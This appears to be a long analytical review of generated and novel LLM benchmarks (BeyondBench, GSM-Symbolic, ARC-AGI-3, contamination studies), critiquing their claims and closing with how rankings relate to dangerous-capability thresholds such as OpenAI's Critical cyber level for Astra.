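BeyondBench claims more than 10^15 instances for every task, but its worked examples give more than 10^12 for two of them, a chess puzzle with queens and a logic task. With 10^12 instances, the expected number of repeats in the first calculation rises from 0.001 to 1. Some counts also include trivial variations as separate questions. The total of 10^18 for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, includes versions that differ only in the letters used to name the pegs.

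Srivastava and colleagues also point out that real training data is not a random sample of all possible questions. Popular puzzles appear on many websites. If a generator tends to produce them, repeats will be more common than the formula predicts.

### Changing the numbers in old questions

The simplest generators start from questions people have already written. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each template has conditions that keep the question sensible. For instance, if children share apples equally, the number of apples has to be divisible by the number of children.

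The team checked that no original number remained in a template, and that putting the original numbers back gave the original answer. They read ten samples from each template. After testing the models, they also reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, in case the question was faulty.

They then made 50 versions of each question, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the new tests, plausibly because the original questions had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing only the names in the questions affected scores less than changing the numbers.

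The scores also varied between versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could explain gaps of that size, which the paper takes as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on 50 tests of 100 questions will typically span about 18 points. The fact that the original questions were so often relatively easy is better evidence of a problem.

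### Building tasks from rules

Other generators need no original question. *DyVal* (2023), an early example, builds problems from networks of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. In an arithmetic problem, the first points hold numbers and each later point combines earlier ones, for example by adding two of them. The program describes the network in sentences and adds a question about the final value, and it can make the problem harder by using a larger network.

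Two years later, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators with verifiers, covering algebra, logic, geometry, computer code and games. A tester can change a problem's difficulty, its structure, such as the number of dimensions, or only its style, such as variable names. Changing the style should leave the difficulty unchanged, so it is useful for checking whether a model depends on familiar wording.

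Moving from easy to hard settings lowered the results of OpenAI's o3-mini by 72% on code tasks and 34% on graph problems. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the models' abilities are shallow, but the drop alone doesn't show this, since people also do worse on harder problems. They also claim that no two generated instances are identical, which can't be true at every setting. One task is to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words, and only 17,576 three-letter strings are possible.

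Developers also use such libraries to train models, and *TRON* (2026) provides 520 generators of visual puzzles for that purpose.

*CLASHarness* (2026) generates computer-use tasks rather than puzzles. The tasks involve conflict between several agents, and programs check the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed about 25% of the tasks when limited to 20 steps on each. Its average score on the individual checks was about 0.63, so it often got part of a task right. Whoever writes the verifier has to decide whether partial success counts.

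### BeyondBench's tasks and scores

BeyondBench has 44 tasks in three suites. The Easy suite contains 29 tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers or finding its average. In the Medium suite, models continue five kinds of number sequence, in 49 variations. The Hard suite has 68 variations of ten kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The often quoted total of 117 variations covers only the Medium and Hard suites.

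The paper describes the Hard suite as NP-complete, a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. This is wrong for at least two of the ten puzzles. A short recipe gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and a standard method quickly finds the best order for multiplying a chain of matrices. BeyondBench uses that method to check the answers.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, 85 of them open-weight. They gave open-weight models 1,000 instances of each task variation and, to save money, gave commercial models 100 per task. GPT-5, which could use tools, came first in the Hard suite with 71.7%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 61.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, the best open-weight model, scored 59.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.2%. Older open-weight models scored far lower, including Qwen2.5-72B at 33.4% and Llama-3.3-70B at 27.2%. GPT-5 scored 97.3% on the Easy suite, so that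 suite was already close to saturation.

The paper claims that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K score only about 50% on equivalent generated tasks. But the chart behind this claim compares ordinary benchmarks with the Hard suite, which includes tasks such as sudoku that are not equivalent to school maths problems. ArxivRoll's index of overestimation also compares tasks that are not equivalent.

Some differences between models may come from the format of their replies. A version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra training in mathematics scored 12.6% on the Hard suite, 21 points lower than the ordinary version. The share of its replies in a format the program could read was also 21 points lower. The paper concludes that mathematical training harms this kind of reasoning, but the same model scored 9 points higher than the ordinary version on the Medium suite.

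The verifier itself may be faulty. In the Medium suite, the share of replies in the right format is exactly 92.00% for most models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5. Such different models are unlikely to make the same number of formatting mistakes. More likely, the software rejects a fixed share of replies, which could lower every model's score.

BeyondBench also shrinks puzzles if the solution might not fit within a model's output limit. This prevents a model from failing only because it ran out of space. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, n disks take 2^n − 1 moves and each move takes about 12 tokens, so eight disks take 255 moves and about 3,060 tokens. But models with different limits could then get puzzles of different sizes, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that every model saw identical problems.

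A more serious weakness is that the main results all use seed 42, which is public along with the program. Anyone can recreate those questions and train on them, so the ranking is no better protected than a static benchmark. The tester can easily fix this by choosing a new seed for each round and rerunning all the models. The team did use another seed to make practice problems when it studied the effect of a developer training on the generator's output.

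### What changes when models can use tools

GPT-5's first place depended on tools. Srivastava and colleagues ran some models again without them, then with Python, and finally with Python, a calculator and web search together:

| Model | No tools | Python only | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% |
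| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.6% | 41.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |

On the Hard suite, GPT-5 scored 9 points below GPT-OSS-120B when neither had tools, and the two were level when both had the same tools. The main ranking instead compares GPT-5 with tools to GPT-OSS-120B without them, and the paper treats the 12-point gap as evidence that commercial models are ahead. Gemini's figures are also inconsistent, because its 56.2% in the main ranking is supposed to be a result without tools.

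Python helped most where a solution takes many steps. It raised GPT-5's score from 12.3% to 67.2% on full-size sudokus and from 34.2% to 78.4% on the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, the model has to carry out a long procedure in writing and keep track of every step, while with Python it has to write a program that does the work, so the test measures a different ability in each case.

Python alone added 26 points to GPT-5-nano's score, a calculator alone added 9, and web search added less than one, but together they added more than 47. The paper doesn't explain why the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

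The tests with web search are the clearest evidence that new questions prevent models from looking up answers. Search raised GPT-5's score by 16 to 17 points on three sets of published maths problems, but on the Hard suite it added 0.5 points in one of the paper's tables and 1.5 in another.

### The age of the scores

The BeyondBench scores show what models could do in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year and has since released GPT-6, so the ranking is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

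Neural networks, the type of program behind language models, can solve hard sudokus, although GPT-5 scored 12.3% on sudoku without tools. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained a network with only 800,000 parameters on 1,000 hard sudokus, and it solved 99.999% of the 422,786 in the test. But they built it for this kind of puzzle, so its score doesn't show how newer language models would do on BeyondBench.

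### Questions written by a language model

Rules work poorly for subjects such as medicine or law, where questions depend on a lot of background knowledge and answers come in many forms. Stojanovski and colleagues list this among the limits of their library. A language model can write questions on any subject. Researchers also use models to write games, as o1 did for gg-bench, and scenarios for testing conduct.

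One way to keep such questions accurate is to base them on a document. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had language models write questions from sources such as textbooks. The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.91 with a ranking based on human-written questions. Accuracy correlated less strongly, at 0.74, so the generated questions were better for predicting how models would rank than how many human-written questions each would get right.

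*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) needs only a short description of the subject to generate a test. One model lists how the questions should vary, writes a scoring guide and then writes each question with an expected answer. Other models answer the questions, and a panel of models from different companies judges the answers. No solver checks that a question makes sense. One published example, on drug interactions, describes a pregnant woman who is also taking oral contraceptives. The question had to combine a moderate interaction with a pregnant patient, and the model seems to have used a well-known interaction without accounting for the pregnancy.

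To show why new questions matter, Apartsin and Aperstein trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions from a set called SciQ. They compared it with GPT-4o mini on those questions and on 100 new ones:

| Model | The 200 public questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before training | 0.625 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after memorising | 1.00 | 0.74 |
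| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.81 |

The small model beat GPT-4o mini on the questions it had memorised and fell behind on the new ones. Its drop from 1.00 to 0.74 is much too large to be luck. The reversal is less certain, because a gap of 7 points on 100 questions could easily be chance. The training also raised the small model's score on new questions by 21 points, so it learned something more general than 200 answers, perhaps partly how to answer in the required form. The paper calls the new questions "fresh held-out items", so it is unclear whether CoEval wrote them or they came from an unused part of SciQ. They show the effect of memorisation either way, but they test CoEval's generator only if CoEval wrote them.

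In a separate check, Apartsin and Aperstein compared 400 questions written by CoEval with 491 items from five public datasets and found no shared run of 13 words. Direct copying from those 491 items is therefore unlikely, but the questions could still be paraphrases or translations of them, or copies with one word in every dozen changed. The check also left out most possible sources, since some of the five datasets contain hundreds of thousands of items and the rest of the web is far larger.

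The paper acknowledges that this check can't show what was in a model's training data, but it still claims that new questions cannot have appeared there. A language model that writes test questions was trained on much the same web text as the models it tests, so it can reproduce a familiar textbook question in new words without anyone intending it. This is called soft contamination. A program that draws random numbers doesn't have this particular problem, though the people who wrote its rules may have chosen a familiar puzzle.

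### What generation adds to secrecy

Like a secret list of questions, a generator prevents models from learning the answers in advance. It also lets researchers measure how performance changes with difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues found that most open-weight models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. They attribute such collapses to a lack of mechanisms for keeping track of a problem and going back to correct mistakes.

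Part of the drop comes from the length of the answer. Five disks take 31 moves and six take 63. If a model solves the puzzle with five disks 80% of the time and is equally likely to go wrong at every move, it should succeed 64% of the time with six disks, 40% with seven and 16% with eight. Complete failure at six is a steeper drop than that, so length can't be the whole explanation. A tester needs success rates at every size to make this comparison. BeyondBench also reports 80% to 90% success on four-by-four sudokus and less than 10% on nine-by-nine ones, but two sizes can't show whether performance falls suddenly or gradually in between.

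A generator also lets testers run as many tasks as their budget allows. For a model that succeeds half of the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. In *CLASHarness*, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high changed its result on 56 of 600 tasks, with 33 new passes and 23 new failures. The gain of 1.7 points could be chance (p = 0.23). If the true gain is that size, a tester would need about 2,600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. However, extra tasks make the result more precise only for the kinds of task that the generator can produce, so 50 versions of each of 100 school maths problems still cover only 100 kinds of problem.

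Finally, the method can be public while the questions stay unknown until the test. Anyone can inspect the rules and the verifier beforehand, and the tester can publish the seed afterwards so that others can recreate every question. A tester could still try ten seeds and publish only the result they like best, much as a developer can enter ten versions of a model and advertise the one that scored highest by luck. The tester could prevent this by announcing in advance which future lottery draw will supply the seed.

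## Why a new question may still be a familiar one

A secret seed prevents a developer from training a model on the questions in a particular test. But the developer can still run the same public generator a million times with other seeds and train on the results. The test questions would then be fresh, because the model had never seen those exact instances, but not novel, because it would have practised that kind of task many times.

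### From a fresh question to an ability

The usual argument for generated tests has four steps:

1. The generator drew the questions at random from a huge number of possibilities, so the model has almost certainly never seen them.
2. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question it has never seen.
3. The model must therefore have worked out its correct answers.
4. A model that can work out these answers has the ability the test is named after, such as logical reasoning, and will show it on other tasks that need it.

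The first step holds if the generator is large enough and the seed is secret. The second and third also hold, apart from lucky guesses. The fourth doesn't follow, because the model may work out the answers with a method that is useful only for this generator's questions.

If a generator of subset-sum puzzles always uses exactly three numbers in the answer, a puzzle with 40 numbers can be solved by checking at most 9,880 combinations. Without that pattern, it would call for a clever search, because the list has about a trillion subsets. A model trained on many of these puzzles could learn the pattern without being told. It would then score well on new puzzles from the same generator, but might fail if the answer had ten numbers.

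Developers have good reason to train models on task generators even if they don't want to cheat. Reinforcement learning rewards models for succeeding at tasks, so a program that writes tasks and marks the answers provides unlimited practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes training on similar puzzles has already weakened two of its tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In both, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. The official scores come from secret puzzles, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get around the secrecy. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, most secret ones will resemble at least one in the training data.

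The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers. This is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on millions of similar puzzles, and it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the model's score.

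### Near-duplicates in the data of an open model

Olmo 3's training data is public, so outsiders can measure this kind of exposure directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of the model's later-stage training data and 1% of its pretraining text for duplicates of test questions. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, however different the wording.

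The search used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For every question in two programming tests, the team took close matches from each of five training datasets and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to flag duplicates. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the flagged pairs.

They found at least one duplicate in the training data for every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 75.9% of a set of Codeforces problems. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a program that does the same job with different names. Common filters missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

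The team calls its counts lower bounds because the AI judge missed some duplicates and the search left out most of the pretraining text. But the Codeforces figure could be too high. Each problem had up to 500 candidate matches, so if the judges wrongly approved 0.3% of them, about 78% of the problems would seem to have a duplicate. When the team checked only the closest match for each problem, 28.4% of the problems had a duplicate, and false positives affect that figure much less. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates.

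To see what duplicates do to scores, the team split three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the questions or rewritten versions. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related test. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Test | Training items | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
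| MuSR (murder mysteries) | exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | rewritten | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrased | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | rewritten | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The results on MuSR fit the paper's title best. Olmo 3 improved just as much on mysteries it had never seen in any form, but not on a different set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, which is what one would expect from a model that had practised on a test's generator. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles throughout, so a small gain in ability might not have shown up. Some of the improvement may also come from imitating a stronger model, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from.

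The other two tests support the title less well. Training on paraphrased logic puzzles gave almost no benefit, and about half of the ZebraLogic questions were already in Olmo's training data word for word, a mistake that its developers have since fixed. With MBPP, training on rewritten exercises helped more on a related but separate set of Python problems than on MBPP itself, which looks like ordinary learning.

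The team also tested a proportion of duplicates that it considers realistic. It mixed 500 rewritten MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test, into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than the same models trained without the duplicates. But the team based the proportion on the rate of duplicates for MBPP, and it had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment therefore estimates what would happen if MuSR's murder mysteries were duplicated as widely as MBPP's beginner programming exercises.

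### When practice counts as ability

One reply is that it doesn't matter how a model became good at a task. People also learn to reason by doing exercises, and if practice on one kind of puzzle makes a model better at other things, the practice has produced an ability.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives evidence that this can happen. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and used no mathematics problems in either stage. They then gave it 32 attempts at each problem in OlymMATH-Hard, a set of very difficult competition problems, and the share it solved at least once rose from 16% to 36%. The model also got better at puzzles with larger grids than those it had trained on.

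Earlier studies were harder to interpret. Enigmata included mathematics in the training, so its gains in mathematics might have come from that. Two others trained models only on puzzles but mostly measured first-attempt success on easier problems.

A gain of 20 points on such different problems can't come from learning the quirks of a puzzle generator. The model had presumably learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, and training on the puzzles may have led it to use that knowledge more persistently or to try more approaches. Still, success within 32 attempts is much less useful than success on the first, and the worked examples may account for part of the gain.

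Practice on generated tasks sometimes carries over to other tasks, but a score on the practised generator can't show whether it has. A developer can find out by training on some generators, keeping others out of the training completely, and comparing the gains. If a model improves by 20 points on new instances from the practised generators and by 15 on the others, most of what it learned is general. If it improves by only one point on the others, most of what it learned is specific to the practised generators. The model also needs to score well above chance on the held-out generators, or a lack of improvement means little.

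Outsiders usually don't know which generators a developer has used, but they can change the rules of a familiar task. In the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, a disk can move to any peg. If it can move only to a neighbouring peg, moving n disks from one end peg to the other takes 3^n − 1 moves instead of 2^n − 1, so three disks take 26 moves, close to the 31 that five disks take under the usual rules. A model that can reason about the puzzle should do about equally well on the three-disk variant and the ordinary five-disk puzzle, while one that has only learned the standard solution should do much worse on the variant. This variant also appears in textbooks, so a careful tester would invent several new rules.

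Comparing public and secret seeds from the same generator tests only whether published instances have leaked into training data. A tester publishes the instances from some seeds, withholds the others, and waits for developers to train new models on web text that includes the published ones. If those models do better on the published instances, some of those instances have leaked. One such experiment began in 2026 but has only starting scores so far, because it must wait for new models. The comparison would not detect training on the generator itself, which would raise scores on both sets equally.

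### Programming in obscure languages

Another approach is to keep the problem the same and ask for the answer in an unfamiliar form. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in languages invented as jokes or curiosities. Brainfuck has only eight commands. A Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. All of these languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, has about 340 to 60,000 times as many projects labelled Python as it has for each of them.

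The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The best result in the obscure languages was GPT-5.4's in Befunge-98, where it solved nine problems (11.2%) after seeing error messages and revising its code. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels in any of the obscure languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made almost no difference. These results date from spring 2026 and don't include GPT-6 or the current Claude models.

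Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to unfamiliarity, but acknowledge that the languages are difficult by design. Most programmers would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck, and the paper has no human scores for comparison. Its results also fit poorly with scarcity as the main cause. Brainfuck has 2,028 labelled projects and Befunge-98 has 86, but the best score was higher in Befunge-98. Models solved a few problems in Shakespeare, which has only 11 projects, but none in Whitespace, which has 125.

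A fairer test of novelty would use a new language that people find easy to learn, such as Python with different keywords and a few changed rules. The protection that obscure languages offer is also less permanent than it looks, because a benchmark gives developers a reason to train on them, and developers could use free interpreters to check any number of practice programs. Sharma and Chopra argue that this training would waste money because nobody uses the languages for real work, but that was true only before the benchmark existed.

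### ARC-AGI-3 and its unexplained games

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a small studio designed 135 games by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few buttons, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to discover the rules by trying things.

The designers also tested whether the games were different enough from one another. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and intentionally different, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier ARC tests.

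The score rewards efficiency. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and the test ends a run once the model has used five times as many actions as a person typically needs. A model that completes only the first of five levels, and uses five times as many actions as a person, gets about 0.3% for the game. A very low score can therefore mean that a model passed some opening levels slowly.

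*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game, in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. A typical person may not be able to finish all of them.

Verified scores were below 1% at launch, and they have risen very quickly since. The July figure in this table comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

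| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some early failures therefore came from memory problems rather than difficulty with new games.

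But some were failures to cope with new games. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by the two models, both from spring 2026, and reported that they often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout and wasted its moves on rules that didn't apply. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of another game with a wrong theory of how clicking worked, then failed the second level.

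By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The official ranking leaves out systems built specially for the test, but the foundation can't inspect what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained on, and any of them could have generated thousands of similar games. Such practice could only teach a model how to explore games of this kind, but the model would still have to discover the hidden rules of each private game during play. These scores are therefore good evidence that models can adapt to new rules within a familiar format.

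Specialised systems have also done well with much less computing power. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs a compressed open model on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% in the final ranking, and that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. This time, the hand-built tasks stayed novel for about six months before the best model saturated the test using its provider's adapter.

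### Text newer than the model

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, avoid writing questions at all. They collected 7,000 samples of text published in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and program code, and measured how well 80 models predicted each one. These were base models, which have been through pretraining but have had little or no training in following instructions. The score is the size to which a model's predictions could compress the text, as a percentage of its original size:

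100 × (−Σ log₂ p) / (8 × number of bytes)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the text before it. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 adds ten, so a lower score means better prediction. In the main comparison, Google's Gemma 4 31B came first with 6.00%, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 9.88%.

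This test has no answer key to leak and no formatting rules for a model to break. Its text is fresh for any model that finished training before July 2026, but it is meant to be a familiar kind of text, because pretraining consists of predicting material such as news articles and code. Some passages may also be old, since a code file from July may contain lines that programmers have copied for years, and an article may quote an earlier one. Tan and colleagues accept that a recent date alone doesn't guarantee a clean test.

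Compression scores were strongly associated with accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam whose questions have leaked widely. Larger models do better on both, so the association doesn't show that good compression causes good reasoning. The method also needs the probability of every token, which companies often don't reveal for their commercial models. And once developers train new models on a collection of text, it is no longer a fair test of those models.

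### Faults in the generator

A generated test can also mislead if the program that generates the tasks makes bad ones. A person who writes 100 questions by hand will probably notice an impossible one, but a mistake in a generator can affect thousands of questions that nobody reads.

Difficulty can vary between seeds even when the settings are the same. For example, one seed may produce a subset-sum puzzle with a single solution, and another may produce one with five, which is easier to solve by luck. If a model's chance of success varies between instances with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average difficulty of a four-instance test will typically be off by about 10 points, compared with 1 point for 400 instances. Giving every model the same seeds makes comparisons within one round fairer, but the next round may still be easier or harder.

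Some tasks can be completed without the skill they are supposed to test. ARC-AGI-3's developers checked for this by having programs press buttons at random for up to a million steps. They generally rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier opening levels. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

Marking can go wrong if the grading rules are separate from the data. For example, a generator might produce noisy measurements and ask for the slope of a line through them, with a marking guide that accepts answers from 1.9 to 2.1. If someone later increases the noise, the best answer may be 2.3, which the guide will mark wrong. The usual solution is to have the same program produce the measurements and fill in the marking guide. But then a mistake in that program affects both, so a model may get credit for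 repeating it.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A dispute in 2025 showed how much such faults can matter. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published that June by researchers at Apple, tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four generated puzzles. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the method for one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, hardly helped. The researchers concluded that these models lacked a general ability to solve problems.

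Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. One objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. Six pairs and a boat have only 8,192 arrangements on two riverbanks, so a solver could have found the fault almost instantly.

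Lawsen also objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could write. The solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or roughly 393,000 tokens at about 12 tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one.

These objections explain only part of the result. A list of moves for ten disks takes about 12,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the models were already failing at around that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The program Lawsen asked for is in many textbooks, so a model may have memorized it from its training data. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

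Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments later in 2025, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river puzzles, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still began to fail at around eight disks, even when they could give their moves a few at a time. The apparent collapse on the river puzzle was therefore largely due to a flaw in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi had exposed a real weakness in the models of the time.

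## Whether a rank or a puzzle score can show dangerous ability

Developers decide whether to hold a model back based on specific questions, such as whether it could break into a hospital's computers on its own, not on whether it can solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. A safety-relevant capability is the ability to do a particular harmful thing well enough that the developer needs extra safeguards. It concerns what a model can do if someone wants it to, which is a separate question from what the model tends to do when left alone. Answering that second question requires measures of conduct instead of ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same distinction.

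### A threshold and the decision behind it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and requires safeguards for models that reach them. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that in early August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work and slowed Astra's development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as still preliminary, but the company was already securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework.

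OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that further tests had settled the matter. Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level. OpenAI says a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction at every stage.

That description is hard to test. The tester has to give the model good tools, or a failure shows little about its ability. The flaws have to be new and the targets well defended. There also have to be many targets, so that one lucky success isn't enough, and the model has to work alone for a long time.

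OpenAI acted nearly a month before it was sure. If developers added safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous, those with the weakest tests could delay safeguards the longest. A test therefore often has to rule out an ability, which is harder than detecting one.

Google has a similar framework of critical capability levels. In September 2026 it added lower, "tracked" tiers for weapons-related knowledge and for misalignment, as Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). With a lower tier, the company can see that a model is getting close to the main threshold before it gets there. A week later Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates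 its assessment of thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from the results of "additional static evaluations".

### What equal progress does to a ranking

Suppose three models have ratings of 1,500, 1,400 and 1,300, and a harmful task has a difficulty of 1,700 on the same scale. The Elo formula gives each model's chance of completing the task if we treat the task as an opponent. Over the next year, a successor 500 points stronger replaces each model. The publisher of the ranking keeps the average at 1,400, which it can do because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

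| Model | Published rating in both years | Chance of completing the task, first year | Chance of completing the task, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 24% | 85% |
| B | 1,400 | 15% | 76% |
| C | 1,300 | 9% | 64% |

If the developers had agreed to add safeguards at 50%, all three models would have needed them in the second year but none in the first. The published ratings are the same in both years, and A still beats B 64% of the time. C ranks last in both years, even though it would have needed safeguards in the second, so a low rank is no evidence that a model is safe.

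Real rankings usually give more information than this, because they keep old models on the list for comparison. But the reader still can't tell where the harmful task lies on the scale, however many votes or games between models are added.

Even in a hacking contest, a model's rank can stay the same while the model becomes more dangerous. If models take turns attacking and defending computers, and all improve equally at both, each will win as often as before. But they will find it much easier to attack a hospital whose defences haven't improved.

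An official who uses a general ranking to decide whose models to examine first can also start with the wrong company. On 22 November 2026, almost three months after OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, Arena's text ranking had no OpenAI model in its top 15. Few of Arena's voters are testing whether a model can find new flaws in a well-protected system.

### Anchors and what they cost

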